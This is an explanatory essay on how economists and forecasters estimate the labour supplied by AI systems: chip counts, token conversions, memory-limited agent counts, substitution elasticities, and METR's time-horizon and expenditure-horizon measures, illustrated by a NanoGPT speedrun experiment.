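# Measuring the cognitive labour supplied by deployed AI systems

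## What would it mean to measure the cognitive labour of AI systems?

The cognitive labour of AI systems is the reading, writing, calculating and deciding that these systems do in place of people or alongside them. Economists and AI forecasters have begun to estimate its total, usually as the number of full-time workers, engineers or researchers needed to do the same work without AI. No statistical office publishes such a figure. Labour statistics cover people with jobs and the hours they work, so they leave out AI systems. Estimates therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as the chips an AI company owns or the amount of text its models produce.

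Growth economists want to measure AI labour because labour limits how fast an economy can grow. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) argues that nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies can double the number of AI chips. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce and the economy could grow many times faster than they do now. Forecasters of science have a similar reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) observes that the supply of skilled researchers has driven and limited technological progress, so a forecast has to include whatever AI systems add to that supply.

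Governments have a narrower worry, that AI systems may enlarge the workforce that builds the next AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports on this from AI companies, because much of the evidence exists only inside those companies. Another concern is growth accounting, in which economists attribute growth to measured inputs such as capital and human labour, and assign the rest to a residual called total factor productivity. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, point out that the work of AI systems ends up in that residual, and explore whether "digital labor" should become a separate factor of production.

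### The units

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Training creates the model, and inference is the later process of running it to produce answers or actions. Both need specialised chips. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 processor. A chip that does twice as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because a model working through very long documents is often limited more by how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory than by how fast it calculates.

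An agent is a model that plans, uses software tools and acts over many steps. Each running session counts as one concurrent agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds up the running time of these sessions and divides it by a standard eight-hour day to get a number of agent-workdays. An agent that runs around the clock therefore logs three agent-workdays every calendar day, regardless of how much work it completes. Running time is different from the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The model itself may need far less time.

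The unit for human labour is the full-time equivalent, under which two half-time employees count as one. The corresponding unit for AI is the human-equivalent worker, the amount of AI activity that would replace one full-time person on a stated set of tasks.

"AI labour" can refer to three quantities. Capacity is the amount of AI work the hardware could run if its owner devoted it to that purpose, use is the amount people actually run, and output is the useful work that results. Capacity can far exceed use, since a data centre may be half idle. The gap between use and output is harder to see, because agents fail, repeat one another, or do things of little value that nobody would have paid a person to do. This gap also matters most for the questions about growth and science. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code its teams generate is relatively easy to gather but hard to interpret, while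 measures closer to research progress, such as how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, are complex to develop and validate.

### Quantity times conversion

Every estimate of AI labour, however elaborate, comes down to one multiplication:

AI labour = quantity of AI activity × human work that each unit of activity replaces, on a stated set of tasks.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model generates one billion tokens a day summarising contracts, and uses two million tokens to do as much summarising as a lawyer does in a day. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the service does as much contract summarising as 500 lawyers. This is not equivalent to all the work of 500 lawyers, because lawyers also negotiate, advise and appear in court.

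Chan and colleagues use the identity in this form, dividing the tokens a developer can generate per day by the tokens that correspond to one researcher-day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts with computing hardware rather than tokens. He multiplies the stock of hardware by its efficiency, meaning the research output that one unit of it yields on tasks AI can do, and scales the product to be in units of researchers.

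The quantity can be a capacity, a use or an output, and the conversion rate has to match it. A rate measured on successful runs will overstate the labour in a token count that includes failed runs. The stated set of tasks can also be hypothetical. Epoch AI's headcount covers only tasks that AI systems could already perform when it made the estimate. Chan and colleagues' headcount is a conditional forecast, because they assume AI systems with expert-level research skills that would cost about as much to run as present ones.

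MacAskill and Moorhouse use "AI research effort" to mean the research-relevant cognitive effort of all AI systems active at a given time. Informally, they measure it by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to make an equal contribution. Specifying remote researchers limits the comparison to work that someone could do through a computer, which excludes physical laboratory work. They treat the total as a function of the number of AI researchers and the capabilities of each model, much as human research effort depends on the number of researchers and how productive each one is. A developer with more computing power can therefore raise the total by running more copies of a model or by running fewer copies of a smarter one.

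### Equivalent to whom, and at what?

Anyone using these definitions has to decide what "equivalent" means, and that decision can change the result substantially. The first step is to choose which tasks to compare, because the conversion rate between tokens and human labour varies widely by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5, the OpenAI model in its calculation, uses far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest, but many more for software tasks. For the same number of daily tokens, a conversion rate based on translation would therefore give a much larger workforce than one based on debugging.

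The measure also depends on which human is the yardstick. If an expert needs one hour for a job and a newcomer needs four, the job counts as four times as much labour when measured against the newcomer. A deeper problem is that quantity may not make up for quality. Tadepalli observes that the standard economic model of research counts researchers in interchangeable units of effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He reasonably finds this implausible. Many copies of a mediocre model raise the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid it by including capability in their measure, but they then need an exchange rate between better researchers and more researchers, and nobody has a good one. Chan and colleagues, who need the same exchange rate in their model,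 call it frustrating that the right trade-off is unclear.

A measure of cognitive labour must also specify whether it reports the average or the marginal contribution. METR's (2026) survey of ways to measure agents' ability describes each agent and each human by a curve that gives the score reached for a given expenditure. If an agent scores s_A(x) after spending x, its human-equivalent expenditure is the amount a person would need to spend to reach that score, s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)). METR judges that on most tasks today the agent's curve flattens sooner than the human one. Suppose, for illustration, that $10 of inference matches two hours of human work and $100 matches six. The average return on the $100 is 3.6 minutes of human work per dollar, but the last $90 bought only about 2.7 minutes per dollar. Multiplying a large budget by a conversion rate taken from a small one will therefore overstate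 the labour.

A productivity gain claimed for a whole organisation can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 essay about the AI company Anthropic and its model Mythos Preview, distinguishes several readings of such a claim. One is how much faster every employee would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. Another is how many times more employees of the same quality the company would need instead. The second number is larger, because extra people duplicate each other's efforts and cannot always work in parallel. Redwood Research adds that the share of work done by AI, such as the share of lines of code, is hard to convert into either number. The definition of AI research effort is a headcount, so it matches the second reading.

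Some AI work has no practical human equivalent. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures, which in some ways achieves what MacAskill and Moorhouse put at millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. That figure reflects the cost of a human alternative no one would have paid for, and the cost may be far above what the predictions were worth to anybody. If no human team could reach the result at any budget, the work can't be converted into an amount of human labour. Human comparisons also become less informative when an agent beats people at every budget. METR points out that its expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human with the same money, then has no finite value. The ratio of human to agent cost for a fixed result still works, provided that people can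 achieve the result.

### Ten workers, three or one

Honest counts of the same system's labour can differ widely. Suppose a software company has a backlog of small bugs, each of which takes one of its engineers an hour to fix. One day it runs ten agents for eight hours each. They attempt forty bugs, spending much of their time waiting for tests to finish and starting again, and twenty-four of the fixes are good.

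The agents ran for a total of eighty hours, equivalent to ten extra workers on eight-hour days. Measured by completed tasks, they were equivalent to three workers, because their twenty-four good fixes would have taken the company's engineers twenty-four hours. But nobody knew in advance which fixes would be good, so an engineer spent twenty-four minutes on each of the forty attempts, writing the instructions and checking the result. This took sixteen hours in all, which leaves eight hours saved, or one worker. The company's staffing needs also fall by one worker. The forty bugs would have occupied five engineers for a day without agents, but with agents the company needs four, to cover sixteen hours of supervision and another sixteen hours on the bugs the agents failed to fix.

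The last count depends heavily on supervision time. If supervision took thirty-six minutes per attempt instead of twenty-four, the saving would be zero, even with the same agents and the same twenty-four good fixes. The count by running hours is also unreliable, because it depends on how fast the agents work, and it need not be the highest. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If each attempt had taken fifteen minutes, this count would have fallen from ten workers to one and a quarter, although the company would have got the same fixes.

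Economic models have started to account for the human share of the work. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a worker sets up a project, an AI system attempts it, and the worker reviews the attempt and corrects it where necessary. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) multiplies agents' labour by the share of it that people can verify, so unverifiable labour adds nothing to the total. METR's survey gives the general rule that expenditure should ideally include all costs, not only the agent's inference or the human's time.

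### Can AI labour replace human labour?

How much more an economy or a laboratory could produce depends on how well AI labour can substitute for the human labour it works beside, which even a perfect headcount would not show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, concerns the ratio between two inputs. If AI labour becomes one percent cheaper relative to human labour, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of AI labour to human labour. The firm can easily swap one for the other if σ is high, but needs both if σ is low.

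Economists usually put this into a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For human labour H and AI labour A, output is

Y = [a·H^ρ + (1 − a)·A^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where a is a weight between zero and one. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the product H^a·A^(1 − a).) Let the weight be one half, start with one unit of each kind of labour, and then multiply the AI labour by a hundred. If the two are perfect substitutes, output rises about fiftyfold. At σ = 2 it rises thirtyfold, and at σ = 1 tenfold. At σ = 0.5 it does not quite double, and no further amount of AI labour will get it past two, because the scarce human input holds everything back.

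When σ is below one, human labour is a bottleneck, whereas above one, AI labour can keep raising output even if the human workforce stays the same size. In the model in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), more capable AI reduces the human labour needed for a fixed amount of output at any positive σ, but it reduces the human share of the cost only when σ is above one.

Using a single σ for all work is a simplification, and Tadepalli's model is more realistic. AI and human researchers are perfect substitutes within a task that AI can do, but complements across tasks, because a research project needs all its parts. While AI labour is scarce compared with the range of tasks it can handle, people still do some of those tasks themselves, and the total is human researchers plus AI researchers. Once AI labour is plentiful, that sum no longer holds, and output approaches a ceiling of H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1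 − σ)), where α is the share of tasks AI can do and H is the output of the human researchers alone. If σ is 0.5 and half the tasks are automated, unlimited AI labour raises research output to four times what the humans would produce alone, partly because people move to the remaining tasks. If nine tenths are automated, the ceiling is a hundred times the human-only output.

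## How many AI workers could the existing hardware run?

To estimate capacity, forecasters divide the hardware available by the hardware that one AI worker uses. They have measured what one worker uses in three ways: as the computing power of a human brain, as the tokens a person gets through in a working day, and as the memory a running agent occupies. For the chips OpenAI had in 2025, the brain measure gives about 116,000 workers, while one version of the token measure gives 80 million.

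### The chips and what they are doing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Because installation takes time, about 16 million were running if the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, which Epoch AI infers from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power the company disclosed. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the total between them. Likely uses for the rest include recommending social media posts, generating images and video, biology, and running smaller developers' models. Any estimate of how many AI workers all the world's chips could run assumes that their owners would give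 up these uses.

AI developers use many of their chips for work other than serving finished models. In its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assigned 44% of OpenAI's computing power to inference, or 480,000 H100-equivalents out of 1.1 million. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, gave a finer breakdown of a leading company's computing use in 2025: 40% for training runs, 30% for customers, 20% for generating synthetic training data, 5% for research experiments, 3% for AI systems that help with research and 2% for monitoring.

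Generating synthetic data means running a trained model, so it technically counts as inference. By that definition, 55% of this company's computing power went to inference in 2025, but only 33% went to work for customers or staff. Dean projected 45% and 19% for the last quarter of 2027, because experiments would by then take 35% of the chips. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. If the 2025 split is about right, a company could immediately triple its AI workforce by moving every chip to inference for customers or staff, but it would have to stop developing new models.

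### Dividing by a brain

One long-standing method treats the human brain as a computer and expresses a company's hardware as a number of brains. The usual figure for one brain is 10^15 operations per second. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that this speed was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so by this method one H100-equivalent is roughly one brain.

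Chips rarely reach their peak when they run language models. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's inference chips achieved between 5% and 30% of it, and arrived at about 10^25 operations a day. The rest is division:

10^25 operations per day ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.16 × 10^20 operations per second

1.16 × 10^20 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 116,000 brains.

Epoch AI rounds the 116,000 figure to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own token-based estimate of 7 million. That ratio doesn't follow from the stated inputs, since 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. The two estimates also count hours differently. The 116,000 brains run around the clock, whereas the token-based estimate compares a full day of machine output with a person's eight-hour day. Dividing the same 10^25 operations by eight hours of brain activity gives 347,000 workers, which is about 20 times smaller than the token-based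 estimate.

Much of the remaining gap reflects how little computation a language model needs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 performs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At the speed of human thought, a little over eight tokens a second, that is roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations per second, or at most about half a percent of the 10^15 assumed for the brain. The brain method assumes that an AI worker needs as much computation as a biological one, and there is little reason to expect this of present models. The 10^15 figure is also very uncertain, and a tenfold error in it changes the headcount tenfold. The method is more defensible for systems that do not exist yet, because nobody can measure how much computation they need.

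### Copies of a model

Forecasters in 2023 and 2024 knew little about companies' inference chips, so they estimated capacity from training clusters, which can also run the models trained on them. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the cluster used to train GPT-4 performed about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. At 10^12 operations per token, it could generate 3 million tokens a second. If a person thinks, speaks and writes at about ten tokens a second, the cluster could run the equivalent of 300,000 people. If the comparison is instead with a human brain performing 10^15 operations per second, the same hardware is equivalent to 3,000 people.

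Extending this calculation to future models requires an assumption about how the computation needed per token grows with the computation used in training. Suppose a developer trains a successor with 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation over the same number of days. If each token needs no more computation than before, the new cluster could run 3 billion copies. If the developer enlarges the model and its training data in equal proportion, the model grows a hundredfold, each token needs a hundred times as much computation, and the cluster could run 30 million copies. If computation per token grows in proportion to training computation, the number of copies stays at 300,000 regardless of the cluster's size. Davidson used the middle assumption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, preferred the first, because GPT-4 had come to cost customers less than GPT-3 did at its release,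 and expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

This approach is now less reliable for two reasons. Final training runs account for only a minority of spending on research computing, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the cluster used to train one model is a poor guide to the size of a company's whole fleet. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so ten tokens a second may contain much less finished work than it used to.

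### Counting tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the daily token output of OpenAI's fleet in two ways. The first was based on hardware. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, with two operations per parameter, so 10^25 operations would yield between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, and customers who connect their own software to the models added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion, the same order of magnitude as Google's reported volume at the time.

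Converting tokens into workers is harder, and again Epoch AI tried two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, so eight hours of thought comes to some 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers.

This treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token's worth of human thought. The alternative is to look at what the model needs to finish a job. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for something that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day:

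19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers

19 trillion ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 24 million workers.

The combined median is 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest human employer has 2.1 million staff. The median is near the middle of the range based on METR's tasks and far below the figure based on thinking speed. It probably should be closer to the METR range, because tokens per completed task are measured, while the thinking-speed conversion relies on an analogy. However, METR's tasks are all software-related.

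The interval is wide because several uncertainties multiply. Not knowing the model's size alone makes the hardware-based estimate uncertain by a factor of six, and estimates of the tokens equivalent to a day's work range from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. Better data on chips would do little to narrow the second range.

The estimate also mixes capacity with use. The usage route counts tokens that ChatGPT was already sending to people who wanted recipes, translations and help with homework, so OpenAI could have deployed the 7 million digital workers only by turning those users away. OpenAI's fleet had grown to 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would raise the median from 7 million to about 11 million if the inference share and the tokens per task had stayed the same.

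### Why memory limits the number of agents

Token counts work reasonably well for short conversations. But an agent that works for hours builds up a long record of files, instructions and test results, so its chip is likely to run short of memory before computing power.

To generate a token, a chip has to read two things from its high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, the fast memory mounted beside the processor. One is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The other is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text the agent has read or written so far. Without the cache, the chip would have to process the entire text again for every new token. Agents on the same machine can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a cache for its own work. So, roughly,

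number of agents = (memory − weights) ÷ cache per agent.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, come from cached prompts. Cached tokens are text the model has already processed. Rereading one takes far less computation than processing a new token, but the cache still takes up memory.

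Dean worked through an example for AI 2027, with a custom inference chip that a leading company might have in 2027. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and Dean sets aside another 1.8 for miscellaneous purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches. At about 25 gigabytes per copy, one chip can hold 440 copies, and a thousand chips can hold 440,000. (The dimensions Dean gives for the model would need ten times as much cache, so the calculation seems to rely on compression.)

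Memory also determines how fast the copies run. For each new token the chip reads the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. A company that wanted faster copies could spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. Each copy would then produce 1,350 tokens a second, but the same thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies. Total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading weights and each read would serve only ten copies. A count of AI workers is therefore hard to interpret without the speed at which they run.

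Dean expected a compromise in which the company would run 300,000 copies at about 20 times human thinking speed in the first quarter of 2027, equivalent to 6 million people thinking at a normal pace. For the last quarter, the forecast's detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, equivalent to over 20 million people, while its summary lists about a million copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 50 million. All of these copies would work on AI research, using only 6% of the company's computing power. Dean kept the share that low because adding more AI researchers would leave too little computing power for their experiments.

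The hardware forecast has held up well. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold and 12 to 16 million were running. The memory assumption looks less reliable. Dean assumed that each copy would keep an average of 20,000 tokens in its cache, but Epoch AI's more recent standard for agent work is 262,000. With caches thirteen times as large, the chip in the example would hold about 34 copies instead of 440, unless the model also stored each token more compactly.

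### Agents per chip

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index rates chips by how many agent requests they can serve at once. The Russian technology site ixbt.com describes the index in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, so the score depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on calculating speed. By this measure, one GB300, an Nvidia chip of the Blackwell Ultra generation, does the work of eight H200s from the generation before Blackwell, although its advantage in peak 8-bit calculation is much smaller. H100-equivalents therefore understate what newer hardware can do for agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that inference capacity grew nearly twice as much as computing power. The index is a model of the hardware, however, and when Epoch AI checked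 it against the open model Kimi K3 running on GB300s, throughput was about half of what the index implied.

Direct tests avoid some of this uncertainty. According to NVIDIA, the AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents, including their reasoning and tool use, and counts how many can run at once without missing a speed target. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4. One reason for the large gap may be that, under the formula above, a modest increase in memory can multiply the space left for caches when a model's weights nearly fill a machine's memory.

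The number of agents that existing hardware can run depends on the service target and the workload. Forkast lists service levels from 20 to 180 tokens a second, with limits on how long an agent may wait for its first token, and reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for GB300 systems at the slowest level. Wccftech gives a figure of about 61,400 for the same hardware. SemiAnalysis built a second benchmark from agent traffic because its older tests used single exchanges of up to 8,000 tokens in and 8,000 out, whereas real agents work over many turns, reuse long contexts, call tools and launch bursts of sub-agents.

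### Hundreds of millions of agents

Memory also limits the production of AI chips, so forecasters can use memory supply to project how many chips will be made. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study by Jason Li that converted projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 into the number of GB300-equivalent chips they could equip. Multiplying that number by the number of agents each chip can run gives the agent population. Even the figures for past shipments involve some guesswork. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split, which matters because the H200 has 76% more memory.

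Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the existing hardware could run about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents using frontier models. The low end comes from Claude Fable 5, the most demanding of the five models compared, at 30 to 60 million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least demanding, the hardware could run about 1.9 billion. The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents by a factor of more than thirty on the same hardware.

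The benchmark result allows a rough check. If Li used a figure close to 57.5 agents per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.9 billion agents correspond to about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and the frontier models would run at only one to five agents per chip. Most of those chips did not exist when the period began. Epoch AI, in an analysis of a possible shortage of computing power, counted 1.5 million GB300s worldwide at the end of 2025. At the same ratios, these could run 86 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or between 1.5 and 8 million on a frontier model. Older chips, Google's own processors and all chips sold since would add to that.

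The study converts agents to full-time employees by hours worked. An agent can run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees. Stewart gives the total as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, which implies an unrounded range of 33 to 171 million agents. Li and Bye round the upper figure to 700 million. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.9 billion agents convert to 8 billion employees, about the world's population. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

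Li and Bye make clear that this step counts hours, not work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts agents at 10 to 100 times human speed on code and documents, but notes that they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people when they operate ordinary software through its screens. Quality is a separate problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organisation's own work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Multiplying by 4.2 would be right only if an agent did as much useful work per hour as a person, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

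The headline range of 140 to 720 million also assumes that every chip runs agents continuously. If only 20% did, the share Li and Bye assume for paid inference, the range would fall to between 28 and 144 million. Even that would require many customers. Li and Bye calculate that it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, whereas revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold annually. Delays in building data centres could also keep some of the chips out of service.

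The estimates differ in what they count as well as in how they count it:

| Estimate | Date | Scope | Result | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, copies of GPT-4 | 2023 | The cluster that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 human-equivalents | Ten tokens a second equal one person |
| Dean, AI 2027 | April 2025 | 6% of a leading company's computing power in 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000 fast copies (1 million in the summary) | Short contexts, and a custom chip that arrives on time |
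| Brain method, with inputs from Epoch AI | October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | 116,000 brains, or 347,000 eight-hour workers | AI needs as many operations as a brain |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | October 2025 | OpenAI's daily tokens | 80 million workers | A model's token equals a token of human thought |
| Epoch AI, METR tasks | October 2025 | OpenAI's daily tokens | 2.4 to 24 million workers | Software tasks stand in for other work |
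| Epoch AI, combined | October 2025 | OpenAI's daily tokens | 7 million workers (400,000 to about 300 million) | The two conversions measure the same thing |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | October 2026 | Chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 30 to 170 million agents, with the hours of 140 to 700 million employees | Every chip runs agents nonstop |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | October 2026 | The same chips | 1.9 billion agents, with the hours of 8 billion employees | There is enough work that a cheaper model can do |

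## How much human work does an AI system do per hour or per dollar?

The amount of human work an agent does per hour or per dollar isn't constant, even for one agent on one task. Agents often make quick progress and then stall, while people start slowly and keep improving. An agent that is better value than a person on a small budget can therefore be worse value on a large one.

### Two curves

METR's two curves of score against money spent allow a more exact comparison. In an invented example, a programmer earns $100 an hour and raises the score by one point an hour. An agent's score is half the square root of the dollars spent on it, so $100 buys 5 points, $400 buys 10 and $2,500 buys 25.

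Human-relative cost at a fixed score is the amount of money a person would need to reach that score, divided by the amount the agent needs. At 5 points, the programmer costs $500 and the agent $100, a ratio of 5. The ratio falls to 1.25 at 20 points, and at 30 points the programmer is cheaper, at $3,000 against $3,600. The ratio is the same at every score only if the agent's costs are a fixed multiple of the human's. It is undefined for scores the agent can't reach at any price.

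The expenditure horizon, where the two curves cross, is $2,500 in this example. That doesn't mean the agent saves its owner $2,500. The expenditure saving is the largest gap between what a person would have cost and what the agent did cost. It occurs here after $625, when the agent has reached 12.5 points that would have cost $1,250 from the programmer, so the saving is $625. From then on, the programmer's next dollar buys more than the agent's, and a sensible manager would switch. (This assumes that the agent has not made the programmer's remaining work harder by using up the easy improvements.)

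Evaluators calculate a time horizon by fixing the agent's budget and expressing its score as human working time. With $625, the agent matches 12.5 hours of the programmer's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the cruder version that METR uses for its published horizons. It scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the horizon is the human working time of tasks on which the agent has an even chance of success. Pass-or-fail scoring loses information about near misses, but it needs only one human measurement per task instead of a whole curve.

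If agents win at every budget, the expenditure horizon breaks down because the agent and programmer curves no longer cross. Other measures can break down too. The saving may have no maximum if the agent's next dollar always buys more than the programmer's. A time horizon requires tasks that the agent fails, and a continuous time horizon requires a person who can match the agent's score. Human-relative cost still works. The expenditure horizon can also be unreliable well before agents win at every budget, because when the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

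### Speeding up NanoGPT

In July 2026, Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimated both curves for a real problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

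METR based the human curve partly on interviews. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speedup, or roughly 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were more than a third too low, so METR scaled up all of its estimates. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost could be much higher, because this figure leaves out some 500 further hours that one contributor reported spending over a year on thinking and talking about ideas.

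For the agent curve, six models worked alone from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for testing its ideas. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went to these tests rather than to the model's tokens. METR then re-ran the improvements the agents had reported, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that only look faster.

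GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real speedup. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, with a real speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300 with about 1%. At 16 hours per percentage point, these two did the equivalent of 24 and 16 hours of human work. The $10,000 budget would have paid for 67 hours of a researcher's time, so an agent that used all of it supplied much less labour per dollar than a person would have. A less wasteful testing setup would narrow the gap, but METR doubts it would have raised the maximum speedup.

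The competition's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was fit to adopt, which reduces their contributions to about 14 and 8 hours. One rejected change froze part of the model just before it reached the target accuracy, which was too specific to this contest. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, but described most of the changes as fiddling with settings.

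The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human labour instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400, more than the run's budget. The experiment is better evidence that the newer models found real improvements and the oldest did not than it is for any particular exchange rate between AI and human work.

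It is also already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and newer models have come out since. It also doesn't cover people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tested this. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up that saved about three and a half hours of human labour on this task. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much labour either model supplied in total.

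### Time horizons and token budgets

Time horizons cover many more tasks than a single experiment can. *How to game the METR plot* puts the horizons of the leading 2025 models between one and four hours. On the revised task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set. If a model had a four-hour horizon at the end of 2025, this trend would put its successors at about 23 hours by late November 2026.

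That number is an extrapolation, and horizons of this length are hard to measure. Even the January set had few tasks that the newest models could not do. Without such tasks, the estimate depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

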